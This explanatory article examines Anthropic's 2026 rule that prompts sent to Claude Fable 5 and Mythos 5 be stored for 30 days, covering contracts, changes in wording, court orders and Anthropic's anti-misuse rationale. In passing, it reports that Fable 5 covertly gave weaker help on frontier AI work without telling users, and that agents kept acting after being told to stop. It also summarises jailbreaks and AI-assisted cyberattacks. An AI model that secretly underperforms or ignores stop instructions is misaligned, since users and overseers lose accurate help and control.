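# Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule for Claude Fable 5 and the privacy objections of business customers in 2026

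## Zero data retention and the release of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude language models, released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model. It set a new condition that all customer prompts and model outputs be stored for 30 days. The condition also applied to companies that had previously used Claude under zero data retention (ZDR), where the supplier does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering a request. Some of these companies objected on grounds of confidentiality, contract or regulation. In September Anthropic announced a replacement that moves the stored data into infrastructure the customer controls, and in November it opened the system to customers in beta.

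### What happens to a prompt

A hosted model runs on machines that belong to its supplier or to a cloud company such as Amazon. The customer's software sends those machines a prompt, including any attached files and code, over the internet, and they send back an output. They need the prompt in memory to produce the output, but writing a copy to disk is a separate step, and whether it happens is mostly a matter of policy. Before Fable 5 existed, Anthropic already kept a copy for most business customers. Under the terms in its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, it deleted the prompts and outputs of customers of its API (the interface through which other software calls the model) within 30 days.

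Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, encrypts its traffic to the model, and Anthropic encrypts the disks that hold stored data, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. This protects the text from outsiders, but Defra, the British environment department, warns its staff in its *Claude Code* guide that Anthropic can still read prompts and responses to provide the service.

Customers can also use Claude through a cloud platform, in which case a company other than Anthropic may handle their data. According to the version of Anthropic's *API and data retention* that preceded the June rule, the cloud provider was the data processor (the party that handles data on the customer's behalf) on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Requests made through Microsoft Foundry, however, went on to Anthropic's own infrastructure.

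How much a prompt reveals depends on the tool used to write it. A person typing into a chat window chooses what to paste, while a coding agent, a program that lets a model run commands and edit files to complete a task, collects its own material. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that Claude Code runs on the developer's computer and has access to the files in the project directory, the command line and the recent history of changes to the code. Claude Code sends whatever it reads there to the model.

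Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a small example in which a developer asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests, opens the source file and the test file, edits the code, then runs the tests again and reports that they pass. The test errors and the contents of both files go to the model, so a one-sentence prompt leads to the supplier receiving two files and the results of several commands. Each new request to the model also includes the conversation so far, and a complex task can chain dozens of such steps.

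Real jobs can be far larger. In Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 had carried out a migration across a codebase of 50 million lines in a day. Such a job presumably passes much of a company's code through the model, and no employee chooses the files. The same tools can search and write documents, so the material need not be code.

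### What zero data retention covered

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the supplier does not keep a stored copy of the customer's data. Before June 2026, Anthropic defined ZDR as not storing customer data at rest after returning the response, except where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. Anthropic was already offering this in 2024 to some enterprise API customers, subject to its approval. Claude Code customers on the Enterprise plan could not switch it on themselves either. According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, the company confirms that the account qualifies and then enables ZDR for one organisation at a time.

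Zero data retention covered the main API for sending messages to Claude, and Claude Code when a company used it under a qualifying commercial account. It did not cover the chat interface of the Team and Enterprise plans, or some API features that cannot work without storage. Data from batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests to be answered later, was kept for 29 days, and uploaded files were kept until the customer deleted them. Even for covered traffic, Anthropic kept the results of its safety classifiers, the automated systems that examine prompts and outputs for signs of harmful use. If a session was flagged as a violation of its usage policy, Anthropic could also keep the prompts and outputs for up to two years.

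ZDR also applied only to the supplier's copy of the data. Claude Code saves a plain-text transcript of each session on the developer's machine, for 30 days by default, and the customer is responsible for that copy.

Companies wanted ZDR because a supplier that keeps no copy of their data cannot leak it or be forced by a court to hand it over. Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, lists privileged legal communications, medical records, client documents and financial data as the material at stake. Lutkus is a lawyer writing on the site of a security vendor, which benefits when readers are worried, but the point about confidentiality does not depend on that. Some customers had a more mundane reason. Anthropic had once required ZDR of any organisation that wanted to use the Claude API in compliance with HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records.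 It had dropped that requirement by the time Fable 5 appeared, but some health companies may well have built their systems around ZDR to meet it.

### Storage, reading and training

A supplier can have different rules for storing a customer's prompts, letting its staff read them, and training new models on them. People often treat these as one issue when they argue about data retention.

Under Anthropic's standard business terms before June 2026, the company stored prompts for up to 30 days but did not train its models on them unless the customer chose to provide them for that purpose. If a consumer left the training setting on, Anthropic kept their data for five years and used it in training. Because a supplier can keep text while promising never to train on it, Vercel, a web-hosting company that passes its customers' requests on to many models, treats zero data retention and a ban on training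 as separate controls. Zero data retention also prevents later training, since the supplier has no stored text to use.

A prompt can be stored for 30 days and deleted without anyone having read it. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which sets out the June rule, no employee can read the retained conversations by default. People can review them only through a controlled route, for instance after an automated system has flagged possible harm. Under ZDR, classifiers still checked each prompt as it passed through.

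Under the June rule, a ZDR customer's ordinary traffic would be stored even if no classifier had flagged it, and a person might read it in some circumstances. The rule did not change Anthropic's position on training. Anthropic said it would not train new Claude models on the data, so companies that feared their code would end up in the next Claude were objecting to something it had ruled out. Companies whose contracts forbade any third party to keep a copy still had a real problem, because the promise about training did not affect storage.

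### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched the same model as two products on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was released to everyone with extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of approved organisations, at first the cybersecurity partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic calls models at this level "Mythos-class" and places them above Opus, previously the top tier of its general range. It released the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, in April only within Glasswing, because it judged the model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities too dangerous for general release.

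The safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos are mainly classifiers. When they detect a request that involves cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or that looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing system, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and reported that they were triggered, on average, in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, a Fable user was in effect using Mythos 5, which is why the retention rule covered both models. This also made the rule commercially important, because a company that insisted on ZDR could keep using Opus 4.8 but not Fable, the better model.

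Anthropic also drew complaints in launch week over limits on the model's capabilities. It disclosed in its 319-page safety document that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Researchers and developers protested within hours, and Goldman (2026) reported the next day in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had apologised and would make the limits visible. Complaints from those days about Anthropic's openness may therefore be unrelated to data storage.

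### The American restriction of June 2026

On Friday 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one named company. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any export, re-export or domestic transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including giving access to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody, three days after Fable 5 had gone on sale. Its other models stayed available.

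The government's reasons are known mostly from Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter, but Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards (a "jailbreak"). The model then identified a number of software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic answered that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

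None of these accounts links the order to data retention. Anthropic cited the 30-day rule in its own defence, as a way to study and stop jailbreaks, but conceded that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and Anthropic promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds "as quickly as possible".

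These events make usage of Fable 5 in its early weeks poor evidence of how customers took the 30-day rule. No company could use the model between the evening of 12 June and 1 July. When it returned, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A company that stayed with Opus 4.8 in July might have been avoiding a stored copy of its data, but it might as easily have been avoiding false alarms, or a model that the US government had already made unavailable once. What companies said and wrote about the rule is better evidence for that period.

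### Timeline, June to December 2026

- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the 30-day rule takes effect.
- 10 June: Microsoft tells its own employees not to use Fable 5 for work, according to Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026).
- 12 June: The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic switches them off for all users.
- 26 June: The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations.
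- 30 June: The government lifts the controls.
- 1 July: Fable 5 is back on Anthropic's own services.
- 27 July: Anthropic faces criticism as the only major AI lab not to have signed a letter defending open-weight models (those with published parameters), as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*.
- Late July: The Wall Street Journal counts the 30-day rule among the causes of a Silicon Valley backlash against Anthropic.
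- 19 August: OpenAI previews a misuse-detection system that preserves ZDR, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).
- Late August: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, previews the replacement for the rule on CNBC, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.
- 1 September: Fable 5.1 goes on general sale, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).
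- 1 September: Anthropic announces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), and temporary ZDR for eligible customers until it is ready, in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.
- 9 November: Anthropic adds Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to the models subject to the rule, listed in Anthropic's *Covered Models*.
- 23 November: Enterprise customers can now keep prompts and responses on their own servers, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.
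- 25 November: EFS is in public beta, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.
- Early December: The 30-day rule remains the default for all six Fable and Mythos models from version 5 onwards, with EFS as the alternative for eligible organisations, according to the current version of Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

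## What the June 2026 rule required, and when data could be kept longer

Anthropic set out the rule on a help page for business customers, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. According to the page as it stood on 10 June 2026, the company stores every prompt sent to a Mythos-class model, and every output, for 30 days on every platform where customers can use the models. Anthropic gave "trust and safety purposes" as the reason, since some attacks become visible only when its systems can compare many requests.

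The rule applies to what Anthropic calls Covered Models, which at launch were Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic can add any later model whose abilities, for example in software engineering or cybersecurity, are a substantial step up from earlier models and create a higher risk if misused. It refers to "capability thresholds" but gives no figure for them, so customers cannot work out in advance which models will be added. So far, every new Fable and Mythos release has been. Anthropic listed Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 31 August, the day before Fable 5.1 went on general sale. Customers' existing terms continued to apply to models outside the list, such as Opus 4.8.

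### Who had to change anything

Most of Anthropic's customers did not have to do anything. Nothing changed for consumers on the Free, Pro and Max plans, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Nothing changed either for businesses on the standard 30-day terms, or for companies whose staff used the Enterprise plan's chat interface, which ZDR had never covered.

The remaining organisations had zero data retention (ZDR). Some had it for the API, which they manage through the Claude Console website. Others had it for Claude Code on the Enterprise plan, or for Claude on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry.

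Anthropic began storing these organisations' data only after they had agreed to it, not automatically on 9 June. Fable 5 was unavailable to them until someone with the authority to do so turned retention on. A developer who tried to call Fable from a ZDR account got an error message that retention had to be enabled.

Some companies encountered the rule through another supplier's product. GitHub (2026), which offers Fable 5 inside its Copilot programming assistant, warned customers on launch day that Anthropic would keep their prompts and outputs. It left the model off by default for Copilot Business and Enterprise, so an individual programmer could not accept the new terms on an employer's behalf.

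### Turning retention on for one workspace

Anthropic lets API customers divide their account into workspaces, each with its own keys and settings. To use Fable, a company can turn on retention for one workspace and keep ZDR in the others.

According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, an administrator or owner opens the data retention page in the Console, selects the workspace, chooses 30-day retention and accepts the contract terms that appear. The change usually applies to new requests at once, but in rare cases it takes up to an hour. Requests that the workspace sent earlier under ZDR stay unstored. The default workspace cannot be changed this way because its retention setting belongs to the organisation, so a company that had been running everything there would first have to create a new workspace.

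The setting covers all of a workspace's ordinary API traffic, whichever model it goes to. If a company's developers call both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 from the same workspace and an administrator turns retention on, ZDR no longer applies to that workspace. Anthropic then stores the Opus requests too, even though Opus is not a Covered Model. Anthropic's assurance that the rule does not affect other models therefore holds for a ZDR customer only if the customer uses Fable in a separate workspace.

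Claude Code follows the settings of the workspace it is signed in to, so whether Anthropic stored a copy of a project depended on which workspace the developer used. The tool gathers files on its own, and Anthropic's settings could not control which projects developers opened from the Fable workspace. A company that wanted to keep client code out of storage had to control that itself.

Customers who used Fable through other routes had less precise controls. On Microsoft Foundry, the setting applied to an entire Azure subscription, the account unit through which a company buys Microsoft's cloud services. A company with ZDR had to create a second subscription for Fable. For Claude Code on the Enterprise plan, the setting applied to the whole organisation, and Anthropic offered to set up a separate test organisation for customers who did not want to change their main one. Customers on Bedrock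 and Google's platform turned retention on in their own cloud environments, and Anthropic said the stored data would stay there.

A company can later turn retention off again for a workspace, unless the workspace uses customer-managed encryption keys, in which case the setting is locked. A company that adds its own keys as a precaution therefore can't return that workspace to ZDR.

### What the customer agreed to

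The administrator who turns on retention accepts Section F of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the part of the contract that governs particular products. Section F was new, since an earlier version of the terms ends at Section E. Under Section F, the customer agrees that Anthropic may retain prompts, outputs and "other data regarding Customer's use" of Covered Models, and may carry out safety reviews of this data. The section expressly overrides any ZDR commitment Anthropic had made to the customer.

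The 30-day limit and the rules on approved reviewers and access logs appear on help pages, not in Section F. Anthropic can edit those pages without asking customers to sign anything, and it did so within seven weeks of the launch. The clause a customer's administrator accepted gives Anthropic a right to retain data and sets no time limit, so a company that had promised its own clients a fixed deletion date would have had good reason to ask Anthropic for that date in writing.

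Anthropic said in the earlier contract that its technology gave it no access to customers' data on Bedrock or Google's platform. The new terms make that statement subject to Section F, under which Anthropic processes Covered Model data from those platforms on the customer's behalf, and the customer agrees to confirm this to the cloud provider.

### Protections for the stored copy

The promise not to train on the data is the best supported, because Anthropic's main business agreement already prohibited training on customer content. In the known exceptions, the customer chooses to allow training, either by paying for a model adapted to its own data for its own use, or by joining the Development Partner programme, which lets Anthropic train on what the customer submits. Looking back on the rule in September, Anthropic said it had never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and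 never would.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic had also ruled out using the stored data for anything unrelated to safety. It said it would use the data to recognise new attacks and to reduce false positives, where a classifier wrongly flags harmless material. That probably means using customers' prompts to test or adjust the classifiers. This would be consistent with the promise not to train new Claude models on the data, but a company that had heard only "no training" might not expect it.

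Anthropic also limits who can see the data. In June it said that employees could open a conversation only if it had been flagged as potentially seriously harmful or the customer had asked them to in writing. Only a small set of approved reviewers had this access, and their software stopped them from exporting, copying or downloading the text. Every access was recorded in a log that the reviewers could not alter or suppress.

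A log of this kind mainly discourages employees from looking at data without good reason, and helps Anthropic investigate if one does. Customers do not learn of an access from the log alone. Anthropic offered "access transparency audit logs" as a separate option for eligible organisations, presumably so that they could see when their data was accessed.

The other option for eligible organisations was customer-managed encryption keys. When Anthropic holds the keys, it can decrypt the stored data whenever it needs to. A customer that holds the key can withdraw it in an emergency, which makes the stored copy unreadable. While the key is in use, Anthropic's safety systems can still read the text, because they need to read it to work. Customers had to ask their account team about these controls, so a small company could not count on getting them.

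Finally, Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days, with exceptions for safety and legal duties. Anthropic changed the wording of the safety exception most.

### Changes in the wording

In June, Anthropic referred customers who wanted more detail to a technical white paper on the threats to the retained data and the controls against them. The July version of the help page still mentioned the paper, but the current version does not. The help pages are therefore the main public statement of the terms, so small differences between their versions matter more.

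By 26 July Anthropic had retitled the page *Data retention practices for Covered Models* and rewritten the passage on access and deletion. The table compares the June text with the July text, which Anthropic still uses.

| | 10 June | 26 July onwards |
|---|---|---|
| When staff can read a conversation | Only after a flag "for potential serious harm", or at the customer's written request | Only through a "controlled access path", for example after an automated flag "for potential harm" |
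| Reviewers' software | Prevents export, copying and downloading | No mention |
| Safety reason for keeping data past 30 days | The data is part of a safety investigation | Automated systems have flagged the data |
| Legal reason for keeping data past 30 days | The law requires it | The law requires it |

The June text listed only two routes for staff access. The later version gives an automated flag as an example, so there can be other routes, which Anthropic does not name. It also drops the word "serious". Anthropic could now open a conversation in a wider range of cases without contradicting its own page. It is not known whether it has done so, and the new text does bar staff from reading conversations by default. The later version no longer mentions the written request, possibly only because "controlled access path" now covers it.

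The missing sentence about export is harder to interpret. Anthropic may have kept the same software and only shortened the description. But a security officer who had relied on that sentence in an internal approval in June could no longer cite it in July.

The most substantial change is to the deletion exception. "Safety investigation" suggests that a person has looked at something and opened a case. Under the July text, an automated decision is enough to exempt a conversation from automatic deletion, even if no one ever looks at it. Classifiers make mistakes, so some innocent business data may be kept longer than 30 days, though Anthropic describes all such exceptions as rare.

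There are two reasons to doubt that Anthropic's practice changed between June and July. First, its general terms for business customers already let it keep content that its classifiers had flagged as violating its usage policy, so the June page may have described the exception too narrowly and the July page may have corrected it. Second, Anthropic was revising its wording elsewhere at about the same time. Its page for consumers referred to "trust and safety classifiers" in June and to "automated trust and safety systems" by July, with the same retention periods, so Anthropic seems to have been making its help pages consistent. But in November its page listing the Covered Models still had the older exception for a "safety investigation", so a customer could find two different tests for keeping data longer on two current pages.

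On 9 June, the page that lists the Covered Models already included the phrase "at least 30 days", so the phrase is not a later loosening of the rule. Anthropic describes a "30-day minimum retention by default" on that page. The help page used "for 30 days" from the start, and GitHub told its customers "up to 30 days" on 9 June.

"Up to" sets a latest date for deletion, while "at least" sets an earliest one. Anthropic had promised API customers on standard terms that it would delete their data within 30 days, so it could meet both commitments only by deleting the data on exactly the thirtieth day. The practical difference is probably small, because Anthropic adds in the same sentence as "at least" that it then deletes the data automatically. It probably chose that wording to make clear that customers cannot ask for a shorter period. The wording does not give Anthropic an open-ended right to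 keep ordinary traffic, but it also does not guarantee deletion on day 30.

Only one later change clearly helped customers. Anthropic now exempts organisations from the rule once it has notified them that they may use Fable with ZDR, a temporary permission that came with the plan for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

### A request sent on 1 July

Suppose a software company had turned on retention for one workspace, and on 1 July, the day Fable 5 came back into service, a developer there used Claude Code to send the model a request containing two source files and some test results. Three things could happen to Anthropic's copy of the request.

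Usually, Anthropic's automated systems examine the request, find nothing, and delete it at the end of July without anyone reading it. For those 30 days, however, the copy is exposed to the leaks and court orders that ZDR guards against.

Text from an agent's work can be kept somewhat longer, because Anthropic counts the 30 days from the time it receives each request, and an agent's later requests repeat the earlier ones. If the developer kept the same session going until 10 July, the last request could also contain the files from 1 July, and that copy would be due for deletion around 9 August.

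In the second case, a classifier flags the request, perhaps because the developer asked the model to reproduce a weakness in the company's own login page, which is legitimate work but resembles an attack. Under the July wording, the flag exempts the request from automatic deletion, and an approved reviewer may read it.

The help page on Covered Models gives no time limit for this case. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reported that Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for up to two years if it flags policy violations, and Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* gave the same period. Anthropic's general terms for business customers also set a two-year limit, and they let it keep the classifiers' scores for up to seven years. Anthropic could therefore keep the developer's files until mid-2028 and their scores until 2033.

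The same two-year period had applied under ZDR, so the June rule made little difference to requests that a classifier caught on arrival. But it gave Anthropic more time to flag requests. Under ZDR, a classifier checked each request once, as it passed through. With a month of traffic in storage, Anthropic's systems can return to a request that looked harmless on 1 July and connect it with others that arrived on 20 July. Anthropic gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will get through. An automated test suite that calls the model repeatedly with small changes might look rather similar.

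What counts as a flag is less clear. If every request that Fable's safeguards hand over to Opus 4.8 also exempted the conversation from deletion, a company that used Fable heavily would soon have a lot of material in long-term storage. Anthropic describes the exceptions as rare, which suggests that it applies a stricter test. Its general terms suggest the same, because the two-year retention period in them requires a flag for violating the usage policy, and asking a question about cybersecurity is not in itself a violation. But the July help page requires only a flag for "potential harm", and Anthropic does not explain there how the two tests relate.

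### The song-lyrics preservation order

In the third case, the law prevents Anthropic from deleting the request. Companies in a lawsuit generally have to keep material that may serve as evidence, and a court can order them to preserve specific records they would otherwise delete.

Anthropic received such an order in the summer. On 30 July, the legal news service Mealey's reported in *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026) that a federal judge in California had required the company to preserve more than 500 million individual prompts and outputs. Half were to be selected at random from before 28 January 2026, and another 250 million at random from between that date and 24 March. Anthropic also had to keep any records from the period that contained certain terms relevant to the dispute.

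The dispute is over Anthropic's use of song lyrics to train Claude. According to the *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, three copyright suits over this were pending before Judge Eumi Lee in April, two brought by Concord Music Group and other publishers and one by BMG. The date of 28 January probably comes from the publishers' second suit. Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026) reported that they filed it that day, accusing Anthropic of downloading pirated lyrics through BitTorrent file sharing. The publishers presumably want the records to see how often people ask Claude for lyrics and what it gives them.

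Anthropic released Fable 5 11 weeks after the last of the dates, so none of these records can have come from it. The 30-day rule therefore did not create them, and the order is not evidence that the rule harmed anyone. The records are also unlikely to be ordinary API traffic, because on its normal schedule Anthropic would have deleted a prompt from March long before the end of July. They are more likely to be saved chats, which Anthropic keeps until the user deletes them, or material it was already holding for the litigation.

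The order shows that a stored prompt can be kept longer than the supplier's own deletion policy allows, for reasons unrelated to the customer. Because the records are selected at random, the sample can include those of people and companies with no connection to music publishing, regardless of how they behaved or whether a classifier flagged their prompts.

This order does not cover the developer's 1 July request because of the request's date. If a court had issued a similar order in July covering current traffic, Anthropic would have had to keep the request past its deletion date, for as long as the court required. If the developer had used an older model under ZDR, Anthropic would normally have had no copy to preserve.

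A court had already imposed an order of that kind on OpenAI. The law firm Duane Morris' briefing *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) describes the case, a copyright dispute over training on The New York Times' content. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate certain output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI asked the court to reconsider or narrow the order, and the court refused within days but eased the requirement by October. Anthropic's exception for data that it is "legally required to keep" would apply to an order like this, and under Section F the customer has already agreed to the retention.

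## Why Anthropic said it had to keep the data

Anthropic's case for the 30-day rule starts with what the new models can do. At launch, it wrote that Mythos-class models could make cyberattacks substantially easier and cheaper. It also worried that someone could use Mythos 5 to design a dangerous virus, because the model had done well on a difficult step in designing the viruses that deliver gene therapies, which requires the same skill.

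Fable 5's classifiers block such requests as they arrive, but Anthropic did not expect them to stop everybody. Participants in a bug bounty had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards, without finding one. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale, and it wanted a record it could review to do so.

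Keeping a record also helps detect misuse that looks harmless one request at a time. According to Axios, Aleah Houze, head of product policy at Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, told reporters in August that a person might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A system administrator could have good reasons to ask either question, but a user who asks both may be preparing an attack.

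Under zero data retention (ZDR), the text of one question is gone by the time the next arrives. Anthropic argued in September that it had to store data long enough to compare requests over time and across accounts, since a sophisticated attacker may use several accounts.

Anthropic was already keeping the classifiers' results for ZDR customers, so it could in principle have compared those results without keeping the text. It has not explained in detail why this would not be enough. The likely reason is that a classifier gives a harmless-looking request a low score, and a long list of low scores reveals little. If Anthropic keeps the text, it can later reread the early requests in light of what followed.

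Anthropic knew that customers would dislike the rule. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, it said it expected the decision to "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, but called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. Since Anthropic accepted this risk, it probably believed its own argument.

### Three threat reports

On the June help page, Anthropic cited two cases from 2025 as examples of misuse that its classifiers could detect only across many requests. In September 2026 it published a third report with newer cases.

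The earliest case appears in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025). A criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from and extort at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, and government and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. The full version, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), places all 17 attacks within the previous month.

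Anthropic banned the accounts when it discovered the operation, then began building a classifier for this kind of activity and a second detection method. It did not explain how it first noticed the operation, or whether a single request would have been enough to expose the criminal. The case shows that one person with an AI model can do a lot of damage in a month, but it only weakly supports the claim about comparing requests.

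The espionage case gives much stronger support. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic wrote that each task the group gave Claude looked legitimate on its own, and that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained.

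Anthropic then spent ten days working out how far the operation reached, while banning accounts and warning the affected organisations. Stored data is useful here too, because investigators need to see what an attacker did before being detected. But the group had already broken into several organisations by then. Comparing requests over time can limit an attack, but it cannot stop the first steps because it needs several requests to compare.

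Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted roughly 50 organisations in fields such as education, energy, healthcare and finance, as well as several government agencies. They took students' personal data from an education-technology company and citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

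The group kept records between sessions so that it could resume its work. Pogorelec cited this operation in November to explain why checking single requests is not enough. It is a good example of an attack spread over many sessions, but Anthropic did not disclose how it found the group or how much history it needed to do so.

None of these attackers used the models that the 30-day rule covers. The 2025 cases came before Mythos-class models existed, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos during the period covered by the September report. The only misuse it reported on those models was attempted distillation, which means using a model's outputs to train a competing one.

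Anthropic says Fable's safeguards greatly reduce its ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks, which may be why attackers used other models. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only about two months of the period. The absence of Fable cases is therefore weak evidence for or against the rule. But the attacks Anthropic found used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which customers could still use under ZDR. If the main concern were how often attacks occur, the rule would have covered Opus as well. Anthropic must therefore be treating Mythos-class models differently because a successful attack with one of them could do more harm.

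### Stolen customer keys

In June Anthropic wrote mostly about customers who misuse the model themselves. It later added that a customer can also be the victim of misuse. Software identifies itself to the API with a secret code called an API key, and anyone who steals a company's key can use Claude in that company's name and at its expense.

rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, picked this out as the more grounded part of the argument. Anthropic had written in the risk report that it had seen attackers use a compromised account or key against the customer's own systems, data, employees or clients. It had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. That is the most direct evidence Anthropic has offered for comparing requests, although "several" is the only number it gave.

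The September threat report described a criminal group that spent roughly three weeks attacking other organisations with a key stolen from a victim. It also described a hacktivist who worked for a month entirely on stolen keys and whose targets included European political parties and media. Anthropic stressed that the keys came from customers' systems and that nobody had broken into Anthropic's.

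Requests made with a stolen key may look like ordinary programming work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explained that this kind of misuse is hard to spot without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour over time. If a retailer's key is normally used for questions about stock levels and is suddenly used to examine another company's servers, a system that compares new requests with past ones can raise an alarm.

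A supplier could presumably detect part of that pattern without the text of prompts, because ZDR does not forbid records that would show a jump in the number of requests or a connection from an unfamiliar network. The text also shows what the requests were about, but Anthropic has not published how many thefts it would have missed without it. It also did not disclose whether any of the customers whose keys were stolen had ZDR. If they were all on standard terms, Anthropic already had 30 days of their data, and at least one thief still continued for about three weeks.

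### Support from outside

On launch day, lebovic, a user of the forum Hacker News, shared the help page in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. At the time, the page included statements from the security chiefs of Stripe and Databricks, a data-software company. Databricks' security chief strongly supported Anthropic's "initiative to bring this new class of safeguards to the industry". Stripe's security chief praised Anthropic for setting a strong standard through transparency about data handling and retention.

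These endorsements carry weight because a security chief's job is to be suspicious of such requests. But Anthropic selected the quotations, and both companies had an interest in the model. Stripe had tested Fable 5 before launch, and Databricks' customers build agents with Anthropic's models. Neither security chief argued that 30 days was the right period or said whether their company had given up zero data retention. By the next day the statements no longer appeared on the page, and Anthropic did not explain why.

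In Anthropic's September announcement of its replacement system, Stripe welcomed the chance to keep conversation logs in its own Amazon cloud environment, under its own security controls. Stripe may have thought all along that somebody should keep the logs and preferred to do it itself, which would make its two statements consistent.

Support from people with less reason to please Anthropic is more informative. The rud.is commentary called the argument a standard one for keeping logs in any security programme, since a system that looks only at single events misses campaigns. It also predicted that heavily regulated customers would leave Anthropic over the rule.

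OpenAI, a competitor for the same customers, also accepted that some risks become visible only across several interactions. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) includes the case of an AI agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. Anthropic likewise mentioned agents that behave destructively on their own. This can happen when the customer's staff have done nothing wrong, so this reason for monitoring does not depend on distrust of the customer.

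### Why 30 days

Most of this supports keeping data for some period, without showing why that period should be 30 days. Help Net Security noted in September that Anthropic wrote only of storing data "for a meaningful period of time" and did not argue that detection needed 30 days.

Anthropic's examples support different retention periods. A program can quickly send all the prompt variations used in best-of-N jailbreaking, so a day or a week of data might be enough to recognise them. But the extortion campaign reached its 17 victims within about a month, and attackers with stolen keys were active for three weeks in one case and a month in another, so keeping data for several weeks looks more reasonable for these threats.

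But Anthropic may not need a record of a whole attack to notice it. A month-long attack might be obvious from any three days of data. A longer record helps most with detecting slow attacks and with tracing an attack back to its start once Anthropic has found it. Flagged data is exempt from automatic deletion, so the retention period only has to cover the time before detection, not the investigation that follows.

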